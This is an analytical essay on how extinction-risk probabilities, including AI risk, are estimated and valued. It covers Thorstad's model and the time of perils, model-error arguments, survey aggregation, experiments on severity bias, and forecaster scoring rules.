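The chance of a vast future depends on how long humanity survives, and a high risk of extinction makes long survival improbable. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity has about one chance in five billion of lasting another 10,000 years. Thorstad (2023) uses this point in *High risk, low reward* to challenge longtermists who think both that extinction is likely and that reducing the risk has astronomical value.

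He starts with a model from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction, after which there is no more value. Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. The probability of surviving this century then rises by f × r. If humanity survives it, it can expect 1/r centuries altogether, counting this one, and these are worth v/r. So

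gain = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Removing a given fraction of this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points and protects a future worth five centuries. Removing a tenth of a 2% risk raises the chance by only 0.2 points but protects a future worth fifty centuries. Both gains are worth a tenth of a century. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would gain no more than one century.

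In this model, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth less to a pessimist. The cut gains 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%.

The work can still have value. If a century contains ten billion lives, removing a tenth of the risk is worth a billion of them. If AI were the only risk and a billion dollars removed 1% of it, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, every $100 would save ten lives, 400 times as many as the same money spent on bednets. But a donation that removed only a trillionth of the risk would save a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty may be better than an action that small.

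Thorstad also considers futures that improve over time. If the value of each century grows in proportion to how many centuries have passed, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 50v at 0.2%. If it grows with the square of that number, the gains are 4.5v and 49,950v. Growth therefore strengthens the case for reducing risk at both levels, but far more at the lower one. Growth by a fixed percentage forever is an exception, because even at a risk of 20%, growth of 25% per century, or about 0.2% a year, would be enough to make the expected value of the future infinite. Thorstad replies that no economist expects exponential growth to continue indefinitely.

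### The time of perils

Pessimists can avoid Thorstad's result if they believe in a time of perils, which means that the risk is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there. Suppose it falls to s per century as soon as this century is over. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect 1/s centuries, counting this one, so the gain is

(f × r) × (v/s) = f × r × v/s

If the current extinction risk is 20% and later risk is 0.01% per century, removing a tenth of the current risk gains 0.1 × 0.2 × v/0.0001 = 200v. This is two thousand times the gain under constant risk. The gain is also proportional to the current risk, r, so a higher estimate of r makes the longtermist case stronger.

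The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk. The last column uses Thorstad's formula for a longer time of perils, and later risk is again 0.01%.

| Risk this century | Risk never falls | Falls after 1 century | Falls after 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 2v | 1.9v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 20v | 13.7v |
| 20% | 0.1v | 200v | 3.0v |

If the danger lasts twenty centuries, a pessimist who puts the risk at 20% per century has a weaker case for reducing it than someone who puts it at 2%, because on her estimate humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving all twenty. Over that period, a higher estimate strengthens the case only up to about 5% per century. Thorstad compares two people who have a 20% chance of dying every day. It makes sense for the one whose danger ends after this weekend to spend a lot on surviving it, while the one whose danger lasts all year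 has more reason to enjoy whatever time she has.

Thorstad finds the arguments for a short time of perils inconclusive, though he sets aside the suggestion that AI itself might end that period. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper complained that this suggestion was the main reason most people believed in a time of perils.

### Replies to Thorstad

*Extinction risk and longtermism* objects that constant risk is a bad model of AI. Asteroids and nuclear war threaten us for as long as we are exposed to them, but the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a single transition that humanity either survives or doesn't. Risk would then be lower in later centuries, but perhaps not low enough to make the gain large. If AI accounts for 15 percentage points of a 20% risk this century and the other 5 remain in every later century, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 0.4v. The gain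 gets near 200v only if the other risks disappear too. The essay considers this possible, for example if a benign AI prevents them.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies to a related paper by Thorstad and argues that longtermists need only some credence in a time of perils. If there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill us before we got there, preventing a catastrophe is a hundred times less valuable than it would be if safety were certain to follow. That reduction makes little difference when the expected number of future people is 10⁴⁸.

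The same reasoning works in Thorstad's model. Suppose someone has a 1% credence that the risk will fall to 0.01% after this century and a 99% credence that it never will. If she puts this century's risk at 20%, removing a tenth of it gains about 2.1v, nearly all of it from the 1% chance that the risk will fall. If she puts the risk at 2%, removing a tenth gains about 0.3v. Even a slight credence in a short time of perils is therefore enough for a higher estimate to strengthen her case. Uncertainty about the size of a constant risk would not have this effect, because the gain is f × v whatever the risk is.

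Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that a civilisation doomed to end within 10,000 years might still create huge numbers of happy digital minds first. The stakes would then be very high again even without a time of perils, but a higher estimate of the risk still wouldn't make reducing it more valuable. If every century after this one were worth a thousand times as much as ours, removing a tenth of this century's risk would gain about 98v at a constant risk of 2% and about 80v at 20%.

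One commenter on the essay thought its arguments might well succeed, but that they changed the case for longtermism. The case would now need the extra premise that some technology, used well, can eliminate every other risk, which the commenter expected would put off many people, including funders. Another commenter objected to the essay's claim that the expected value of reducing the risk is probably infinite. They argued that if any chance of infinite value makes an action infinitely valuable, then every action is infinitely valuable, because every action has some such chance.

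### Which estimate a motivated longtermist would change

An article about Thorstad's paper, Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), remarks that people often assume pessimism is a good way to argue for reducing existential risk. Critics rely on a similar assumption when they charge that the value of the future gives longtermists a motive to overestimate the danger from AI. If risk is constant, a longtermist who raises her estimate from 2% to 20% does not strengthen her case. If she knows this, wanting the case to look strong gives her no reason to exaggerate.

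She may not know this, however. Motivated reasoning depends on what a person thinks would help her case. Someone who has never worked through the model will probably think a higher risk helps, and it does if she believes in a short time of perils.

But people who care nothing for the far future have the same motive. A 2% risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, and a 20% risk means 1.6 billion. For anyone campaigning on behalf of present people, a higher estimate always makes the problem look more serious. A critic who thinks a vast future gives longtermists an additional motive has to assume that they either believe in a short time of perils or don't understand how constant risk affects their argument.

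Longtermists who believe in a short time of perils also have less to gain from exaggerating the risk from AI than from understating the risk in later centuries. Someone who puts the AI risk at 20% can raise that estimate at most fivefold. But lowering her estimate of the later risk from 0.01% to 0.0001% makes her case a hundred times stronger, and hardly anybody will ask her to justify an estimate for a time as distant as the year 3000.

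## Model error and the claim that the probability is at least one percent

A very low probability needs as much support as a high one, whether it concerns the year 3000 or AI this century. Anyone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a billion is relying on some argument, and that argument might be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) develops this point into the best general objection to very low estimates.

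They start from the fact that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has to assume that the calculation contains no serious mistake. A reader who drops that assumption has to add two terms:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Here X is the catastrophe, and P(X | sound) is its probability if the expert's argument is sound. Suppose a report arrives at 10⁻⁹, its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if it is. Then

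P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The reader's probability is a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more reassuring report would hardly change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the sum still gives about 10⁻⁶.

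The chance that a scientific argument is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the reactions of one lithium isotope.

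### Two numbers that need their own support

The rise from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ depends on the two figures of 1 in 1,000, and the second is harder to defend because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Physicists once put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven in New York would convert the Earth into "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. Five years after the collider started running, Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a gap in the safety case. The physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers will always find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous the universe is. Bostrom and Tegmark's corrected limit on the risk from colliders was even lower, at 1 in a trillion per year.

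Model error doesn't set a minimum probability for every claim. Someone who learns that an argument is flawed goes back to the probability she would have given without it, which may also be tiny. A man who miscalculates his chance of winning the lottery is still very unlikely to win. Ord and colleagues accept that people can estimate some probabilities below one in a million, since otherwise nobody could run a lottery. They also discuss the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can prove that it won't, but there is no plausible mechanism, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to have that effect.

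The table starts from an argument that puts the probability of extinction from AI at 10⁻⁹ and shows the resulting probability for different values of the other two numbers.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Extinction at 1 in 1,000 if flawed | At 1 in 100 if flawed | At 1 in 10 if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
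| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

Reaching 1% takes something like a 10% chance that the reassuring argument is flawed and a 10% chance of extinction if it is. But someone who would have put extinction at 10% without the argument already had a high estimate, and model error only kept the argument from lowering it to almost zero. So the formula gives a good reason to reject an estimate of one in a billion, but it can't show that the probability is at least 1%.

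The formula can also lower an estimate. Ord and colleagues note that it reduces extremely high probabilities for the same reason that it raises extremely low ones, and that it barely changes moderate ones. The point about moderate probabilities holds when arguments are rarely flawed, but arguments about AI are much less secure than calculations about colliders. Suppose an argument supports a 10% chance of extinction, but has a one-in-three chance of being flawed, in which case the chance of extinction is only 0.1%. The overall probability is then about 6.7%.

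Ord and colleagues do consider stakes when they discuss the Large Hadron Collider. If people will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues think it would be too bold to assume a probability that low without further argument.

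That is a fair demand to make of people who want to switch on a machine. But the lack of proof that the figure is below 0.15% doesn't mean that it is 0.15% or more. A forecaster who infers that it is has let the stakes set a minimum for her estimate. If fewer lives had been at risk, the limit would have been higher and she might not have asked for the further argument.

A very low estimate needs support from several independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider combined the arguments that they would decay at once, that stable ones would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that any stable ones able to shed it would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Optimists about AI could combine arguments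 in the same way, but the arguments would not be independent if they all assumed, for example, that people will notice the danger in time.

### Chappell and Thorstad on nontrivial probabilities

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, applies the idea of model error to the value of longtermist projects. Suppose a model that deserves 99% credence puts a project's value at 1, and a rival that deserves 1% puts it at a million. The project's expected value is about 10,001, and the first model contributes only about a ten-thousandth of that. To show that the project has little expected value, a critic therefore has to show that the rival model is vanishingly unlikely, not just probably false, or that some equally weighty bad possibility cancels it out.

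Chappell was criticising Thorstad, who had called the time of perils hypothesis (that risk is high now but will soon be very low) probably false. Thorstad concluded that pessimism about extinction may count against the importance of preventing it. The earlier example with a 1% credence shows that Chappell is right about the arithmetic.

Thorstad replied on his blog, Reflective Altruism, with *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025). He complains that longtermists often make implausible claims with too little evidence, then answer critics by assigning the claims a probability such as 1% and pointing out that 1% is enough. He thinks the default probability for such claims is tiny. Anyone can invent more of them, and since incompatible claims about the future can't all be true, most must have very low probabilities. As an example, he invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future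 is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give it a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Thorstad describes the versions of the time of perils behind very high valuations as combining four claims: existential risk is 10 to 20% this century; it will drop within a few centuries; it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000; and it will then stay low, without exception, for perhaps a million or a billion years. He doesn't find it obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵. He also warns longtermists against assigning 1% to one doubtful premise after another. If their case needed a dozen such premises and each deserved 1% given the others, the expected value would fall by a factor of 10²⁴, enough to cut Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the number of future lives from 10²⁴ to one.

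In the comments, Chappell objected that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, not to convince anyone who thinks the true figure is negligible. His original post says that people may give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think that is warranted, as he is inclined to do with the claims of Pascal's muggers. He finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols. Another commenter gave as a reason that people want to survive and will try to bring about a safe period, whereas hardly anyone wants compulsory carols.

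A commenter on Chappell's post tried to show that believers in a time of perils are the overconfident ones, because giving it even a 10% credence seemed to require an absurdly small probability of extinction in each later century. The commenter then found a mistake and withdrew the argument. If the risk in the Nth century is 1 in N, the probability of extinction isn't absurdly small in any century. Humanity then has only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a million centuries, but the expected length of its future is infinite. So an estimate that sounds overconfident may follow from modest answers to other questions.

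### Who has to argue for the number

Thorstad wants longtermists to argue extensively for their probabilities. Chappell answers that neither side's starting credences are right by default, and that treating the other side's as unjustified until proven otherwise is "just stacking the deck". In his view, whoever wants to change someone's mind has to give the argument.

Their disagreement is partly about what a burden of proof can do. It determines how people should act when the arguments are inconclusive. A court that acquits a defendant because the prosecution failed to prove his guilt has not found that he is probably innocent. Similarly, a government might reasonably refuse to impose costly rules on AI until someone makes a better case for the danger, or refuse to let companies build a powerful system until they make a better case for its safety. Neither policy helps a forecaster decide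 whether the probability is 1% or one in a million.

Thorstad's point about incompatible claims is stronger because it concerns the probabilities themselves. He also applies it to AI, and includes among his implausible claims that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk that people can do something about. But the point is weaker against AI risk than against the time of perils hypothesis, which specifies the risk in millions of future centuries that could go countless other ways. Extinction from AI this century is a single event that could happen in many ways, and it implies nothing about what would have happened later.

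The starting probability is also much less extreme. Someone who knew only that humans have lasted about 2,000 centuries might put the chance of extinction in the next one at around 1 in 2,000. To reach 1%, she would need evidence about 20 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. If she started from 10⁻¹⁵, that ratio would have to be ten trillion. The figure of 1 in 2,000 is rough, and all of those centuries passed without advanced AI. Still, a 1% estimate requires far weaker evidence than Thorstad would want for the time of carols. Critics can reasonably dispute whether the case for AI risk provides evidence even 20 times as likely if extinction is coming.

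Thorstad's naming game refutes one defence of a 1% minimum, that nobody can rule extinction out. The same is true of many other disasters. If a forecaster listed 200 independent dangers that she couldn't rule out and gave each a 1% chance of causing extinction this century, she would have to conclude that humanity had only about a 13% chance of surviving them all. She needs a reason to give AI 1% that doesn't apply equally to the other 199. She also can't defend the figure by saying that a 1% risk would be enough to justify action, because that doesn't show how likely the danger is.

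### How averaging over models raises an estimate

Vasco Grilo, commenting on Thorstad's post, suspects the problem is how people weight rival models. He says they usually give even a poor model at least a tenth of the weight it would get if all the models were weighted equally. He imagines asking seven-year-olds what power of distance the force of gravity is proportional to. The correct answer is −2. Suppose 60% of the children choose −2, 20% choose −20 and 20% choose −200. The mean answer is −45.2. Even if the two wrong answers each get only a tenth of an equal share, or about 3.3%, the mean is about −9.2. Physicists have overwhelming evidence against both averages, but the children have no way of knowing that.

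A probability can't grow without limit like this, because it can't exceed 100%. But the weights given to different models can still determine the answer. Suppose three models put the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million, 0.1% and 30%, and a forecaster gives them weights of 93.3%, 3.3% and 3.3%. Her average is 1%, ten thousand times the figure from the model she trusts most. If she cut the 30% model's weight to 0.0033% and moved the difference to the one-in-a-million model, her average would drop to about 1 in 23,000. Someone who says that the probability must be at least 1% because the 30% model might be right is assuming that this model deserves a few per cent of her credence, and she has to argue for that.

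An average of this kind usually lies above the middle estimate even when nobody could fault the weights. Suppose five models are equally credible and put extinction at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median, or middle value, is 0.1%, but the mean is 2.2%. Being wrong by a factor of ten matters more in one direction than in the other: going from 1% to 10% adds nine percentage points, while going from 1% to 0.1% takes away less than one. (If the models clustered near certainty instead, the mean would lie below the median.)

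The mean is the right number to bet on. If each of the five models has a one-in-five chance of being correct, the probability of extinction is 2.2%. A forecaster whose middle model gives 0.1% can therefore honestly report 2% without considering 10⁵² future lives. A critic who saw that her report was twenty times her middle model's estimate might wrongly conclude that the stakes had inflated it.

### A best estimate of 1.6%

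The health economist Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that people who worry about AI have overestimated the danger because they ignore how widely their estimates are spread. He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charity that had said an estimate of 3% would greatly change its priorities. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. He asked each for the probability that out-of-control AI would cause an existential catastrophe if someone builds artificial general intelligence. He also asked for the probabilities of six steps towards such a catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's premises.

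He then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. Low results were common because a single low answer is enough to produce one. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% give about 1.3%.

Bates's best estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results. He multiplied the odds from all the simulations, approximated the 5,000th root because his computer couldn't calculate it exactly, and converted the answer back into a probability. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was 9.65%.

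Several readers objected that the geometric mean is not a probability anyone should act on. One described a game in which a player has either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and a fair coin decides which. Her overall chance is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to only about 9%. If she receives $80 for winning and pays $20 for losing, she gains $5 on average, but she would refuse to play if she relied on the geometric mean. Another reader pointed out that the simulations gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%, and that those worlds alone contribute at least 2.66% to the overall probability, which is already more than the 1.6%.

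These objections succeed if the simulations represent ways the world might be. Bates had some reason to use the geometric mean of odds, because forecasters often use it to combine the opinions of different experts. But he conceded that there was a reasonable case for the ordinary mean, and said he cared more about the spread of the results than about either mean. In his analogy for AI risk, someone is buying a house that has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells her that houses wired by a certain electrician have a 50% chance and all others have a 1% chance. She should now find out who did the wiring, because she would treat the two kinds of house very differently. That is sensible, but until she finds out, an insurer should still base her premium on the average risk.

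The simulations also depend on mixing answers from different people. If someone who gives a high probability to one step tends to give high probabilities to the others, mixing breaks up the very high and very low combinations. Bates recognised this weakness, and recalculated the results with each respondent's six answers kept together:

| Method | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
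| Answers mixed across respondents | about 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

When Bates asked the same people directly for a single probability, the geometric mean of their answers was 23.2%, ten times what their answers to the six steps implied. Much of the gap may come from a few respondents who gave a very low probability for one step, and some answers were missing. But people may also not realise how much multiplying six probabilities lowers the result, or they could be thinking of routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out.

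One commenter showed how much the estimate depends on the number of steps by replacing the survey answers with random numbers between 10% and 90%. Six such numbers multiply to about 1.6% on average, the same as Bates's headline figure, although they contain no information about AI. If the six steps had instead been things that must all go right for humanity to avoid catastrophe, the same random numbers would have given a risk of 98.4%.

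## How stakes could raise a stated probability without being noticed

Choosing which models to average can raise an estimate even if the forecaster never thinks about the stakes. Psychologists have tested whether the stakes also raise estimates by giving two groups the same evidence and telling one group that the outcome is worse than the other group is told.

### The poisoned orchard

The best-controlled experiments of this kind are in *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009). Online volunteers saw three pictures of an orchard, each made up of 2,236 coloured cells representing apple trees. Yellow trees bore bad fruit, and they made up less than 5%, half, or more than 90% of the orchard, depending on the picture. One group read that the bad apples tasted sour, and the other that a pesticide had made them fatally poisonous. Both groups saw the same pictures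 and, for each one, estimated the chance that the farmer's young daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose a tree at random. They could see the proportion of yellow trees, but there were too many trees to count.

The people who had read about poison gave higher estimates for all three pictures. A second study with new volunteers found the same effect, as did a third with different colours and proportions.

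*Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (Harris, 2009), the thesis behind the paper, also describes two studies that used a different story and found no effect. In that story, a bomber is running out of fuel and has to drop its bomb, which may land in a river or explode on the land beside it. People thought an explosion no more likely when the land was a crowded city than when it was empty fields.

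The pilot has no decision left to make, whereas the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard. A sixth study therefore told everyone that the apples were poisonous and varied what the farmer could do. Some people read that he had run out of options. Others read that he was considering an electric fence, which might hurt his daughter, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. The second group gave higher estimates, except when nearly all the trees were poisonous. When the farmer could do nothing, the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from those that earlier volunteers had given for sour apples.

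The table lists all seven studies. The differences in percentage points are calculated from the test statistics in the thesis. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in people's average estimates that the change of story accounts for, after excluding variation due to any other factor in the design.

| Study | People analysed | What differed between the groups | Difference in estimate | Partial eta squared |
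|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | poisonous or sour apples | 5 points | 0.09 |
| 2 | 100 | the same | 3 points | 0.04 |
| 3 | 227 | the same, with new pictures | 3 points | 0.02 |
| 4 | 61 | bomb explodes in a city or in fields | none detected | 0.001 |
| 5 | 110 | the same, with a grid over the picture | none detected | 0.004 |
| 6 | 192 | farmer can act or cannot | 3 points | 0.03 |
| 7 | 205 | aircraft debris falls on a town or on wasteland | 2.5 points | 0.02 |

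The seventh study also varied whether the air force had control over where to train its pilots. Severity raised the estimates when the air force was still choosing a site, but not when only one was available. However, the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that control matters.

### When an underestimate costs more

Harris and his colleagues explain the pattern by asymmetric loss, meaning that errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. His example is someone whose colleague has gone into hospital with meningitis. If she underestimates her chance of catching it, she may ignore the early symptoms and get treatment too late. If she overestimates it, she worries and wastes some time on a check-up. With a cold, neither mistake matters much. Overestimating protects her against the worse mistake, but only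 if she will act on the estimate, which is why control should make a difference.

The lean can be large when the evidence is poor. The five equally credible models from the previous section put extinction at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. A forecaster who wants to minimise the expected harm from her errors, and who thinks each percentage point of error does equal harm in either direction, will name the middle figure, 0.1%. If she thinks a point of underestimation does three times as much harm as a point of overestimation, she will name 1%. If she thinks it does nine times as much, which may seem far too low for extinction, she will name 10%, although her evidence is the same.

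Some engineers do this on purpose when they estimate how often safety equipment fails. They choose formulas that can never return a failure rate of zero, because a zero would suggest that nobody needs to take precautions. A text on risk analysis from the Hoover Institution instead recommends keeping a decision maker's preferences out of the risk estimate and bringing them in later, when she decides what to do. I think this practice is better for published forecasts, as Jeffrey's vaccine example suggests.

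A forecaster can follow that advice only if she notices that she is inflating her estimate. The experiments do not show whether people's beliefs shift or only the numbers they report, but Harris thinks the beliefs probably do. He cites an experiment by Bottom and Paese in which people bargained over a used truck. Each side privately wrote down a guess at the other's limit, and the guesses leaned in the guesser's favour even though the opponent would never see them. When the two sides disclosed their limits, some people kept to their guesses and concluded that their opponents were lying. If forecasts of extinction work the same way, a forecaster could sincerely agree that stakes have no bearing on probability and still give an inflated number.

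Asymmetric loss does not require belief in a vast future, since an underestimate that endangers the eight billion people now alive is bad enough. It can also lower estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, so for them an overestimate that led to restrictions would be the worse mistake. They have as much reason as longtermists to check their estimates for bias, though in their case the bias would be downward.

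### Studies that find nothing, or the opposite

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people overestimate an event's probability because it is severe or because it is rare. Harris discusses evidence that radiographers overestimate the chance that a lesion is malignant, and that weather forecasters overestimate the chance of severe weather. But malignant tumours and severe weather are also rare, and people tend to overestimate the frequency of rare things whether or not they are bad. The same problem would affect any comparison between forecasts of AI extinction and forecasts of ordinary events.

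Studies have mostly found no sign that people judge an outcome more probable because it is good. Bar-Hillel and Budescu collected about 1,300 probability judgments, and people rated the good outcome as more probable than the neutral one in only 30% of them. Harris also found no effect in four studies of good outcomes.

In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, Vosgerau (2010) proposed a mechanism that fits the inflation claim much better than asymmetric loss does. On his account, having something at stake arouses people, and they mistake the arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely, whether it is good or bad. If so, people who dwell on the loss of 10⁵² lives might come to think that loss more likely. But de Molière and Harris (2016) failed to replicate the result, and the evidence in their meta-analysis favoured no such effect.

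Fear might also explain overreaction without any change in the estimate. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that strong emotions make people neglect probabilities and exaggerate the benefits of precautions. A frightened person may put the chance of extinction from AI at one in ten thousand and still demand drastic action, in which case her mistake is in the choice of action rather than the estimate. Fear also doesn't explain the orchard results well. As Harris points out, people usually feel more fear when they have less control, so fear should have raised the estimates most when the farmer could do nothing.

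The most substantial evidence for the opposite effect comes from *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), which reports five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants said which of two patterns had appeared on a screen. One pattern carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or, in most of the experiments, a loss of money. Their answers could not affect the shock or loss, and correct answers earned a bonus. Participants were less accurate when the threatening pattern appeared, because they tended to think they had seen the harmless one.

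The wishful thinking was stronger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. Bonuses up to 200 times as large reduced the effect only in the one experiment where people could take longer and so see the pattern better. Larger losses made people more anxious, but Engelmann and colleagues found no significant increase in wishful thinking. When people stood to gain money instead of losing something, the wishful thinking disappeared and they became somewhat pessimistic.

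These results may fit with the orchard studies, because the people facing shocks had no control and most of those imagining the farmer did. If control matters, someone who feels helpless about AI might underestimate the danger, while someone advising a government might overestimate it. This is a conjecture, since the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, the shock threatened the participants themselves, while the poison threatened an imaginary child. But evidence about AI is at least as ambiguous as a blurred pattern, so a bias toward comforting conclusions could easily affect how people interpret it.

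### From orchards to extinction

In the sixth study's orchard task, people gave an estimate to someone who had to choose a costly precaution, much as forecasters do when they advise governments. If asymmetric loss affects forecasters too, it should raise their estimates for preventable dangers but not for equally deadly dangers that no one can prevent. If longtermists are instead simply overawed by the size of the future, they should overestimate both kinds of danger.

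The tasks are very different in other ways. The volunteers finished in about three minutes and could see the true proportion throughout, while forecasters may spend months on a question and never learn the answer. The answer scale ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, so the volunteers could not give different answers for one in a thousand and one in a million. They also exaggerated small chances for reasons unrelated to severity. When fewer than 5% of the trees were yellow, even the group with sour apples gave an average estimate of 13%.

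We therefore don't know what an effect of 3 percentage points implies for estimates of extinction risk. If severity adds a fixed 3 points, it would turn an estimate of 0.1% into 3.1%, thirty-one times as high. If severity instead multiplies estimates, 3 points on a 50% chance is a relative increase of 6%, which would turn 0.1% into 0.106%. We can't tell from the experiments which is closer.

None of these studies varied the number of future people either. They compared outcomes such as a death and a nasty taste, or a shock and no shock. Supporting the inflation claim would require evidence that raising the stakes further, from eight billion deaths to the loss of 10⁵² lives, also raises the estimate. The finding on larger losses suggests it might not, but those losses differed by only a few euros, which is a poor model of losing humanity's future.

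### Two forecasters and a floor

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if stakes did inflate some people's estimates, their track records would not reveal it. They consider two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it, and G does too, except that he never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing this would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

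The Brier score and the logarithmic score are scoring rules, which grade a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a lower score is better under both rules.

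| Stated probability | Brier, event fails to happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event fails to happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Write ε for G's floor, here 0.01, and p for the true probability of an event below it. On such an event, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². If the true probabilities are spread evenly, this averages ε²/3. Only a fraction ε of all events lie below the floor, so over all events G is worse by ε³/3, or about 0.00000033 per forecast. Under the logarithmic score, the expected difference on an event below the floor is

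p × ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

This averages about ε/4, which makes ε²/4, or 0.000025, over all events.

That tiny difference has to show through a great deal of luck. The variance of each score is roughly 0.1, so the standard deviation of an average over N forecasts is √(0.1/N). The difference becomes as large as one standard deviation when

- logarithmic score: N = 0.1/0.000025² ≈ 160 million
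- Brier score: N = 0.1/0.00000033² ≈ 900 billion

To be 95% sure that F comes out ahead would take several times as many, but the orders of magnitude are about right.

### The same test on the same questions

Those enormous numbers depend on Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that F and G forecast different sets of events, so F may get an unlucky set. In a tournament, everyone usually answers the same questions. F and G would then give identical forecasts for every event at 1% or above and get the same scores on those events. Luck would affect the comparison only through events below 1%.

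If one of those events doesn't happen, G's Brier score is worse than F's by ε² − p². If it does happen, G's score is better by about 2(ε − p). The variance of the difference is therefore about 4p(ε − p)², which averages ε³/3. Under the logarithmic score, the variance is about p × (ln(ε/p))², which averages ε/4. The standard deviations in the table are the square roots of these averages.

After n events below the floor, the expected gap between the two totals is n times the average difference, while luck grows only with √n. F is ahead with a probability of about 95% once the gap is 1.645 times the standard deviation of the total, which requires

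√n = 1.645 × standard deviation / average difference

| | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference per event below 1% | 0.000033 | 0.0025 |
| Standard deviation per event below 1% | 0.00058 | 0.05 |
| Events below 1% needed | about 800 | about 1,100 |
| Events of all kinds needed | about 80,000 | about 110,000 |

About 100,000 shared forecasts are enough under either score. Narayanan and Kapoor's lower figure is a thousand times larger, and their higher one is ten million times larger. Only about 1,000 of the 100,000 forecasts matter, and an organiser could skip the rest by asking only about rare events.

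A simple count works about as well. Suppose G says 1% about 1,000 events. About ten should happen if he is right, but only about five if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. If 1% were correct, five or fewer would happen only about 7% of the time.

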